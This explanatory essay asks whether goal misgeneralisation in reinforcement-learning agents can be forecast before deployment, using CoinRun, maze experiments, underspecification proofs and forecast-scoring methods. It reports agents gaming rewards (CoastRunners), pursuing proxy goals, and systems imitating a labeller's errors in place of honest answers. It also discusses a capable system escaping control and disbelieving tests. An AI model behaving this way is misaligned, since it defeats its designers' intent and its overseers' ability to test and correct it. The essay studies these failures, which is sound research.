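# Can failures of learned agents be predicted before deployment?

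## What would it mean to predict a learned agent's failure?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software by trial and error. Designers place a program, called the agent, in an environment, let it act, and send it a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for turning the agent's observations into actions. Nobody writes this rule by hand. In modern systems it is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and designers can have access to all of them without knowing what the agent will do in a new situation.

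AI safety researchers worry in particular that an agent will do well throughout training, then meet a new setting and skilfully do something its designers never intended. Whether anyone can predict such failures depends partly on what counts as predicting them, and a small video game is enough to clarify that.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward. The levels an agent meets in training, with their frequencies, make up its training distribution. In CoinRun these levels vary a great deal, but the coin is always at the far right.

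In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed only the coin's position. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them in levels where it lay at a random reachable spot. This kind of difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

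Until then, "get the coin" and "go right" had described the agents equally well. Getting the coin was the intended goal, which the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue everywhere. Going right was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned the same, or nearly the same, reward in training. A level with the coin somewhere else is a distinguishing situation because the two goals require different actions there, and the agents had not seen such a level in training.

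### Skill, goal and reward

What happened in CoinRun is called goal misgeneralisation. Informally, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. (Langosco and colleagues also gave a probabilistic definition.) Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents the goal or "desires" to reach it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the system have the capabilities the intended goal demands in the new setting, which excludes an agent that could not reach the coin even if it tried.

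That different problem is a capability failure, in which the agent's skills break down. Langosco and colleagues illustrate it in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the CoinRun image that the agent receives. Two cases from Shah and colleagues show why the distinction matters. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner just as capably and was penalised repeatedly. Its total reward fell well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

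More skill can make an agent's failures worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of which outcomes are good. A better world model leads to fewer blunders, but if the estimate is skewed, it also helps the agent reach the wrong outcomes more efficiently. A forecaster who expects general progress to fix both problems is probably mistaken about the skewed estimate.

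A badly written reward is a third problem, which people often confuse with goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016) trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire and ramming other boats. The reward in CoastRunners didn't match what the designers wanted, whereas the reward in CoinRun did. Langosco and colleagues note that the agent's score in the new setting usually distinguishes the two problems, because a badly written reward yields unintended behaviour with a high score and goal misgeneralisation yields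 it with a low one. Real systems may be harder to classify, since Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that both faults can occur together.

Outside games, companies now use language-model agents to edit files and run commands, and a single task can involve hundreds of such steps, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company OpenAI. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the danger that, over a run that long, even a small gap between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

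### Four levels of prediction

"We saw it coming" can refer to predictions of very different strength. Before anyone moved the coin, a forecaster could have made any of the following predictions.

1. That some failure is possible: "If the coin moves, this agent may not go to it."
2. Which proxy goal the agent will pursue: "It will go right, to the end of the level."
3. In which situations: "It will miss the coin wherever the coin lies off its route, and collect it wherever the coin lies on it."
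4. How often: "Over this particular mix of levels, it will miss the coin in 60 out of 100."

It is easy to warn that an agent might fail. Anyone who notices that the coin never moves during training can do so, and could say much the same about almost any agent, because almost every training environment has some regularity that might not hold later. Such a warning is still useful because it shows a tester where to look, but it is weak as a prediction because it can hardly turn out to be false.

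Naming the proxy goal requires ruling out alternatives. In training the coin lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have earned as much reward as "go right". Moving the coin does not distinguish these two goals, so the researchers built a level whose end wall the character could pass through, and the agents went straight through it. A forecaster who had named the wall as the goal would have been right about every level with a moved coin, but for the wrong reason, and would have discovered the mistake only in the level with the passable wall.

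Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict the situations in which it will fail. An agent that always runs to the right appears to behave well on any level where the coin lies in its path. If its input changes enough, for instance because the image is washed out, the agent stops running anywhere useful and the forecast about its goal no longer applies. A prediction of the situations in which it fails must therefore also specify how much change causes this.

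How often an agent fails depends on how often each situation comes up in use, as well as on the agent itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent misses the coin in 60 percent of the levels where the coin has moved. If the coin has moved in every level, the agent fails 60 percent of the time. If it has moved in one level out of fifty, an agent with the same policy and proxy goal fails 1.2 percent of the time. A claim about the agent's goal sometimes implies a failure rate. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player who could not see the coin would bump into it by accident, which gives the miss rate to expect from an agent that ignores the coin. Their agents missed it rather less often than that.

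A prediction at one of the four levels does not have to build on the level below. Williams and colleagues forecast how often a language model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour without naming any goal behind them. Someone could also identify the goal correctly without knowing the rate. Someone deciding whether to release a system mostly wants the rate, while someone trying to repair the training will get more from knowing the goal.

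### From the plan or from the finished agent

Forecasters also differ in what information they have. Some have only the training plan (the environments, the reward, the learning algorithm and the order of the stages) because no agent exists yet. For CoinRun, such a forecaster would have to reason from the coin's fixed position and from what is known about what such networks learn most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict from a description of the training alone which of two objects an agent would go to in mazes unlike those it had trained on.

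Another forecaster has the finished agent and can run it or look inside the network before deployment. In the OpenAI study, for example, researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as their forecast.

If a forecast based on the training plan is bad, designers can change the plan before they pay for training, for example by placing coins in more varied locations. But the plan doesn't fully determine which policy the agent will learn. When several policies fit the training equally well, Shah and colleagues explain, the one that emerges depends on random effects, such as the network's starting values, and on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some of the solutions that fit rather than others. After training, the forecaster can study the policy that actually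 emerged, but changing it costs more at that stage.

Once an agent is trained, predicting its failures can be hard to distinguish from observing them. A tester who moves the coin and watches the agent run past it has observed a failure on one level. The tester makes a prediction by claiming something about untested levels, or about what will happen after the agent is released to the public. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan (2024) suggests that prediction is also useful within testing. Researchers can check how well they understand a model by writing down what they expect an evaluation to show before they run it.

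### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has to be written down before the forecaster sees the behaviour, or hindsight will influence its details. The OpenAI team registered predictions for the model GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved their method and registered new figures on 20 April. These new figures were not made before deployment, but they were still protected against hindsight because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

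Then comes the question of what to compare the forecast with, which meteorologists had to face in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had spent three months forecasting "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the United States, with these results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
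| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 96.6 percent of the time. Within two months G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of "no tornado" and dividing the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or about 0.23. This counts the 72 false alarms against the forecaster as well as the 23 misses. His second measure also subtracted the hits that random guessing would have produced, which lowered the score to 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one, and got 0.523. Finley's score differs across the three measures, but it is above zero on each, while always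 forecasting "no tornado" scores zero.

Meteorologists now call this skill, which WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* defines as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as random chance or the assumption that nothing will change. Work on learned agents uses the same kinds of baseline. Brown and Young compare their predictions with assigning every outcome equal probability. Williams and colleagues use a harder baseline, the assumption that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model, and overall their method did not beat it.

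CoinRun is a little misleading on this point because the naive forecast, "it will get the coin, as it always has", fails badly there once the coin moves. For most agents on most days, the forecast "nothing unusual will happen" is hard to beat, much as it was for Finley. A safety team that warned about every agent would never miss a failure, but its warnings would be worthless. Showing this requires counting the agents that turned out fine, and a collection of striking failures contains none of them.

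Forecasts stated as probabilities need a finer measure. One common choice, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a failure and 0 for none. A forecaster who puts a 0.9 chance on the agent missing the coin scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it does not, and low scores are good. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic rule instead. If a forecaster predicts a rate *p*, and the behaviour then turns up in *K* of *N* cases, the penalty per case is

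−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

If an agent misses the coin in 40 out of 100 levels, forecasting a 0.4 chance of failure on each level gives an average log loss of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A forecast of 0.5 gives 0.69, and an overconfident 0.01 gives 1.85. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true rate.

When a behaviour is very rare, the ratio between the forecast and true rates usually matters more than the difference to someone deciding whether to release a system. If the forecast is 2 cases per 100,000 and the true rate is 40, the difference is less than 0.05 percentage points, but the forecast is wrong by a factor of twenty. Williams and colleagues therefore report most of their errors as ratios, dividing the larger rate by the smaller.

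## Why does success in training not settle what an agent will pursue?

The reward is a training algorithm's only information about what its designers want. If two goals would earn the same reward in every situation in training, a perfect score is equally good evidence for both, and more perfect scores don't help distinguish them. This can happen even in a corridor of five squares.

### A corridor with one coin

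The squares are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent stands on one square, and a coin lies on another. The agent can move left or right, but a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Each move subtracts 1 point. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after six moves. In training, the coin always lies on square 5, and the agent starts equally often on each of the other four squares.

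An agent that goes to the coin needs four, three, two or one moves, depending on where it starts, so it earns 6, 7, 8 or 9 points, or 7.5 on average. An agent that always goes right makes the same moves and so also averages 7.5. The training algorithm uses only the observations, actions and points, which are identical for both agents however many episodes they run.

Now the coin is on square 1 and the agent starts on square 3. The coin-seeking agent reaches the coin in two moves and earns 8 points. The agent that always goes right walks to square 5, pushes against the wall until time runs out, and ends with −6 points.

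There are far more than two candidates. The agent and coin can occupy the corridor in 5 × 4 = 20 ways, and a policy chooses left or right in each, so there are 2²⁰ possible policies, about a million. Training determines the choice in only four of the 20 arrangements. That leaves 2¹⁶, or 65,536, policies that perform perfectly in training, and only one of them heads for the coin in every arrangement. Most of the others switch between left and right with no consistent goal, and would look like capability failures once the coin moved. "Always go right" is more worrying because it is coherent. It departs from the intended policy in the distinguishing situations, which are the ten arrangements where the coin lies to the agent's left.

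This condition, in which several policies fit the training data and the reward but differ elsewhere, is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any training procedure that can return many models with equally good results on held-out data, which engineers keep out of training and use as a test. Held-out data come from the training distribution, so in the corridor the coin would lie on square 5 in every test example, and the policies would score equally well on the test too.

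### The general result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the argument. Let *U* be the reward the designers use and *U′* some other reward. A training environment is ambiguous between them if, for every distribution of situations available in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for *U* and for *U′*. The two rewards diverge substantially if, on some distribution, possibly outside training, every policy that is optimal for *U′* does very badly by *U*. The corridor meets both definitions, with *U* as "reach the coin" and *U′* as "reach square 5".

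Their lemma assumes a training method that may output any agent that behaves optimally on all the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *U′*, the method may output an agent that keeps its skills in new settings but uses them to pursue *U′*. This is because an agent that optimises *U′* everywhere is also optimal for *U* throughout training, so it is among the agents the method may output.

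The lemma assumes a training method that favours none of the agents that score equally well, but every real method favours some. The lemma therefore shows only that a good training score cannot rule out goal misgeneralisation, not that goal misgeneralisation is likely. Ruling it out requires something else, such as wider training or knowledge of what the method tends to produce.

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in honesty. In one of their examples, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" then fit the training data equally well. They differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the system. A companion theorem covers an engineer who makes mistakes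 in training that a system can learn to reproduce. Honest answers then no longer earn the most reward, so every optimal agent imitates the engineer, which makes the outcome worse but easier to predict than when the training labels are all correct.

An outside observer may also be unable to tell from an agent's past behaviour alone how it will behave in new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how much past behaviour can reveal, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world.

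Exact ties are a special case, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when a few training situations distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose one corridor episode in a hundred has the coin on square 1 and the agent on square 3. The coin-seeking agent now averages 7.505 points and the agent that always goes right averages 7.365. Training in practice stops at policies that are good enough, and this gap of 0.14 points, about 2 percent, may fall within the tolerance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Scale every score to lie between 0 and 1, let *α* be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let *ε* be the shortfall that training tolerates. If *α* ≤ *ε*, some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere still counts as near-optimal, because it loses at most 1 on each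 distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, which averages to at most *α*. They also study training on levels chosen to expose such a shortfall.

### The experiments of 2022

Langosco and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Their coin experiment is still the standard illustration; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, uses it to explain the concept. CoinRun was one of several arcade-style games that they adapted. Unless they state otherwise, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Training on that many levels keeps an agent from memorising routes, but it doesn't separate two goals that coincide on every level.

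Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed it, and higher percentages reduced the misses further. Training could in theory tolerate enough error to hide a proxy goal, but in this game a small share of levels that separated the coin from the far right was enough to prevent many of the misses.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the basic experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50 percent. The team suspects that the trained agent's small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. They then used a proprietary algorithm to construct two candidate rewards from the training data and from unrewarded exploration of 50 new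 levels. A person picked the right candidate by choosing between two images, and an agent trained on that reward collected 71.70 percent of the coins. That choice supplied one bit of information that the original 200 million steps of training did not contain.

In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The agent improved as the region grew but, to their surprise, kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The contrast with the 2 percent of moved coins suggests that the kind of variety matters as well as the amount, since heading for the corner is rarely a bad start when the cheese is always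 somewhere near it.

In another version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time, so the agent could not find it by heading for a fixed position. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It followed colour over shape, although the training reward gave no reason to prefer either.

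In the last game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it already held.

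### What decides between goals that fit

Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They call these conditions "by no means sufficient", because an agent trained under both may still have learned the intended goal.

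Nearly every serious application satisfies both conditions, so a forecaster who checks them for CoinRun learns only that the agent might fail. The conditions give no reason to predict that it will pursue "go right" rather than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

Langosco and colleagues attribute the choice of proxy to inductive bias, and expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on features that are simpler for the network, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often and has more chances to learn from it. Keys are denser in this sense, since an agent has to pick up a key before it can open any chest.

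Even a single training run can produce more than one proxy. The agents in these experiments consist of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the actor's training. Both are built on a shared network and learn from the same levels. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest at the wall where the coin usually lay, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the wall was made passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so a forecaster who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong.

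Simplicity would be more useful to a forecaster as a number, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A rule *p* costs

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

bits, where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule itself, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Take invented figures. A rule based on colour is 100 bits long and wastes 0.3 bits per example, and a rule based on shape is 1,000 bits long and wastes 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 4,500 examples and shape is cheaper after that.

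One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits, and networks had to judge whether each digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour, or in other versions a watermark at the edge of the image, also correlated with the answer. Across the configurations tested, the formula's predictions of how much data would make networks switch from one feature to another had a correlation of 0.976 with the amounts at which they actually switched. More data was not always an improvement, because it moved networks from colour to the digit's shape but also from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the training answers better and could fail in a new setting.

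This result comes from classifiers trained on labelled images and may not carry over to agents trained by reward. If it does, it applies to CoinRun, where "go right" and "get the coin" fit the training levels equally well, so *D* is the same for both and the term with *N* cancels. The agent would then learn the shorter rule however many levels the designers add, unless some of those levels distinguish the two goals.

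Marty and colleagues estimate *L* by training a network on data in which only one feature is informative and measuring how quickly it learns. "Simple" therefore means quick to learn for that kind of network, which may differ from what a person would call simple. The forecaster also has to think of the feature before estimating its *L*, which turned out to be a serious obstacle in the maze with the yellow line.

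### Colour, shape and the green channel

Knowing that an agent prefers colour to shape seems like it would help predict its behaviour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes to find out what caused this preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began by addressing a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which can make objects in the larger mazes disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, line-shaped objects vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. In some of the 89 percent of cases, the agent may therefore have seen the gem but not the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stay visible. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor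 time to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Then they trained 100 agents on the yellow line, varying only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and here it determined the network's starting values and the training levels. When offered a red line or a yellow gem, most of the agents went for the gem, as before, though several showed no preference. When the line was green, many went for the line and others for the gem. When it was blue, some agents lost their skill altogether.

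The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. Training favours neither, but an agent that relies on the green grid will respond to a green line, while one that relies on the red grid will not treat it as a goal. In a test with black backgrounds instead of patterned ones, and a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, with many in between.

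An agent's preference between the red and green lines also predicted its preference between the gem and the red line, but it accounted for only about half of the variation (*R*² = 0.56), and the rest is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about shape. Brown and Young later found, in their own mazes, that shape mattered more than colour.

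In one experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek in effect made an informal forecast. They trained another 100 agents on a red line against black and expected no goal misgeneralisation, because a red line appears in only one grid, which left no arbitrary choice of grid. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly. The researchers write that they cannot explain the result, even though they had just worked out the mechanism in the same maze.

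The words "colour" and "shape" can mislead a forecaster because they name the features that a person notices in the picture. Someone who forecast that the agent would follow colour would have been mostly right about the red line and often wrong about the green one. They would have had no reason to expect this difference unless they had thought about how images are encoded.

### The same training with a different seed

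A model's failure in a new setting has two broad explanations. The training data may have made the wrong feature more rewarding, in which case every model trained on that data should fail in much the same way. Or the data may not have determined which feature the model would use. D'Amour and colleagues point out that retraining can distinguish these cases. If models that differ only in their random seed fail differently, the data did not determine the feature.

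Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina gave a similar result. Two of them behaved almost identically on images from the four types of camera used in training, but on images from a fifth type they differed markedly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

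Language models can differ even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On cases such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", the worst copy got none right and the best got 66 percent. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of trick sentence, and the large differences were concentrated in the sixth.

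Newer and larger systems show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model to 460 hours of clear recordings six times, with a different random seed each time. On new recordings of the same kind, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that had scored best on the clear recordings scored worst. Training on the same recordings for three passes did not reduce the differences between seeds. Adapting the model to 960 hours of more varied speech reduced them but did not eliminate them.

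Some contrary evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics with a few outlying runs. But the study tracked the general course of training and performance on common tasks. Models that are consistent in those respects can still disagree widely on cases that training left open, as with BERT, whose scores on ordinary sentences were also consistent.

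Averages over seeds can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that were trained to add numbers and then tested on longer ones. Some runs succeeded and others failed, so the average score described hardly any of the networks. If agents split between two goals in the same way, a forecast that half of them will go for the gem can be accurate for a batch of agents but useless for predicting what the next agent will do.

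### What a forecaster can still say

Underspecification gives a forecaster a basis for warning that some failure is possible. The forecaster can write down the intended goal and a rival goal, then check whether any situation in the training plan would reward them differently.

Because of underspecification, a forecaster can't identify the proxy goal from the reward and the training score alone. They also need information about the learner, and earlier runs can supply some of this. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments, so anyone who had watched a few CoinRun agents run past the coin could have forecast the next one with some confidence. In the simplified maze with the green line, the same method would at best have given probabilities for what the next agent would do.

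Forecasters can work out where an agent would fail without studying the agent, provided they have thought of the wrong goal it might have learned. The situations in which two goals call for different actions depend only on the goals. In the corridor, anyone can list the ten arrangements that separate "get the coin" from "go right" without knowing which goal an agent has learned. They can then predict that the agent will fail in those ten arrangements if it has learned to go right. An agent that has learned a goal nobody thought of could still fail elsewhere.

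With enough training runs, researchers can estimate what share of agents will end up with each preference, but measuring rare outcomes takes many runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. If the true frequency is 1 in 512, a batch of 100 agents would include no such agent about 82 percent of the time. They note that repeating training at this scale is infeasible for the largest AI models, and that a pattern found in one trained model might not reappear if the model were retrained with another seed. A forecast for such a model therefore has to draw on smaller models, the training history, or the finished model itself.

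## Are these failures explicable only after the fact?

After an agent runs past the coin, its failure is easy to explain. The coin was at the far right in every training level, and the agent learned "go right" because that was easier to learn than "get the coin". If the agent had gone to the coin, we could have explained that just as easily by saying it learned to seek the coin because only touching the coin earned reward. This kind of explanation fits both outcomes equally well, so it could not have predicted either.

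There are three arguments that nobody can forecast such failures. The first is that many different goals fit the same training, the second is that every learned goal has a complicated history, and the third is that "goal" may mean nothing beyond the behaviour already seen. They rest on different premises, so each needs its own reply. People have also recorded some forecasts in advance, which we can check against what happened.

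### The number of goals that fit

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Their online supplement describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks from its owner, or bright colours, and would most likely have a mixture of preferences. All of these produce a red barn. They write "Who knows!" about what the AI would pursue if it became much smarter.

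Applied to forecasting, this means that anyone who predicts one particular goal is guessing, because so many others fit the training equally well. In the corridor example from the previous section, 65,536 policies were perfect in training, including "always go right". A forecaster who gave them all equal weight would put that policy's chance of being learned at about 0.0015 percent.

But weighting those 65,536 policies equally is itself a prediction, and it fits the evidence poorly. A policy drawn at random is as likely to go left as right in each arrangement that training left open, so it would go right in all ten arrangements with the coin on the agent's left only about once in a thousand draws. If training worked like such a draw, agents would nearly always move inconsistently once the coin moved, and coherent proxy goals would rarely appear. Yet the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues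 ran competently to the end of the level across several random seeds, so something in training strongly favoured that policy.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to counting arguments this way in 2024. They pointed out that the same count would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Networks often succeed on new examples anyway, so counting the functions that fit is a bad way to predict which one training will find.

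Inductive bias is a better guide, and researchers can measure it, for example with the description-length formula of Marty and colleagues. But such measurements are narrow, and understanding one case may not carry over to the next, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with their red line. So something does favour one forecast over another, contrary to the counting argument, but a forecaster still has to find out what it is, often separately for each new pair of goals. For a large model that its developers train only once, perhaps nobody has made the relevant measurement.

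### Evolution and human tastes

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that anyone could predict an agent's goals from its training. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the two "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025).

Their main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and in that loose sense it "trained" our ancestors to reproduce. Yet when sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, people didn't queue round the block to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an online poll that offered, for one dollar, a million children around the world who would each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. This is the genetic equivalent of having tens of thousands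 of children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 percent declined. (They advise against taking the poll very seriously, and note that the offer came from "a shady superbeing".)

Food is the other standard example. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty foods led our ancestors to eat healthily, until technology produced Oreos and Doritos. Technology thus widened a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them. In Hanson's paraphrase of the book, an observer would have found it very hard to foresee the human taste for ice cream, sucralose or contraceptive sex.

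The supplement also suggests a mechanism, in which an AI's friendly behaviour is the current balance among many conflicting internal drives. That balance depends on the AI's intelligence, surroundings and inputs, so the same drives may produce a different balance if any of these changes. If this is right, a forecaster would need to know the drives and how they interact, as well as how the AI behaves today.

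Hanson doubts the strong version of the claim, that prior selection or training allows no prediction at all, and the food example supports him. A biologist who knew only what early humans ate could not have predicted ice cream, but could probably have predicted that these creatures would seek out concentrated sugar and fat, and eat too much of them wherever they were cheap. This forecast identifies a proxy, taste, and a situation in which taste is no longer a good guide to health. It also covers sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, since a creature that pursues sweetness rather than energy should like it. A public health official would find this forecast more useful than a prediction of ice cream specifically. Admittedly, it is easy to write now that everyone knows the outcome.

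Evolution is also a limited precedent because it gives us only one training run, so it can't show how much the outcome would vary between runs. People who cite it choose the tastes that turned out strangely and leave out the drives that still lead most parents to feed their children and most people to keep away from cliff edges. We also have no forecast of modern tastes from the ancestral environment to compare with what happened. The examples show that training can have odd results, but they are weaker evidence about whether an informed observer could have predicted those results.

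People also disagree about what counts as training in the human case. A person who likes ice cream has usually eaten it and enjoyed it. If training consists of a lifetime's experiences rather than the history of the species, a taste for ice cream is an ordinary effect of reward, and the example is weak evidence of what an agent will do in a setting where it has never been rewarded.

Unlike evolution, developers can also deliberately put an agent in strange environments, look inside the network, change the training and start again. Selective breeding is therefore a closer comparison, because a breeder watches the animals and chooses which traits to keep. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that the analogy is about the result of a single training run, whereas these advantages belong to the whole development process. They add that the breeding comparison leaves out the last step, in which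 a system tested as a helpful assistant gains options it never had before, such as escaping human control. No test can reproduce that step convincingly, because a capable system may not believe the test is real.

The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on how far the new setting is from anything testers can build. Testers need only an afternoon to build a game level with the coin moved, so the evolution analogy gives little reason for pessimism about an agent in that game. The argument is much stronger for a system far more capable than its testers, and success in mazes is weak evidence against it.

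### Goals as labels

The remaining argument would apply even if training were simple. If a goal is only a summary of behaviour already observed, then saying "the agent pursued a proxy goal" restates the failure without explaining it.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation seems to confirm this. Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory *τ*, the record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. They then compare two kinds of explanation for it. One is an agent, which acts so as to earn some reward *R*. The other is a device, which follows some fixed rule *d* without optimising anything. Nobody knows in advance which reward or which rule applies, so each kind of explanation is a weighted average over candidates:

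*A*(*τ*) = Σ *w*(*R*) × *P*(*τ* | an agent pursuing *R*), summed over the rewards *R*

*D*(*τ*) = Σ *v*(*d*) × *P*(*τ* | the device *d*), summed over the devices *d*

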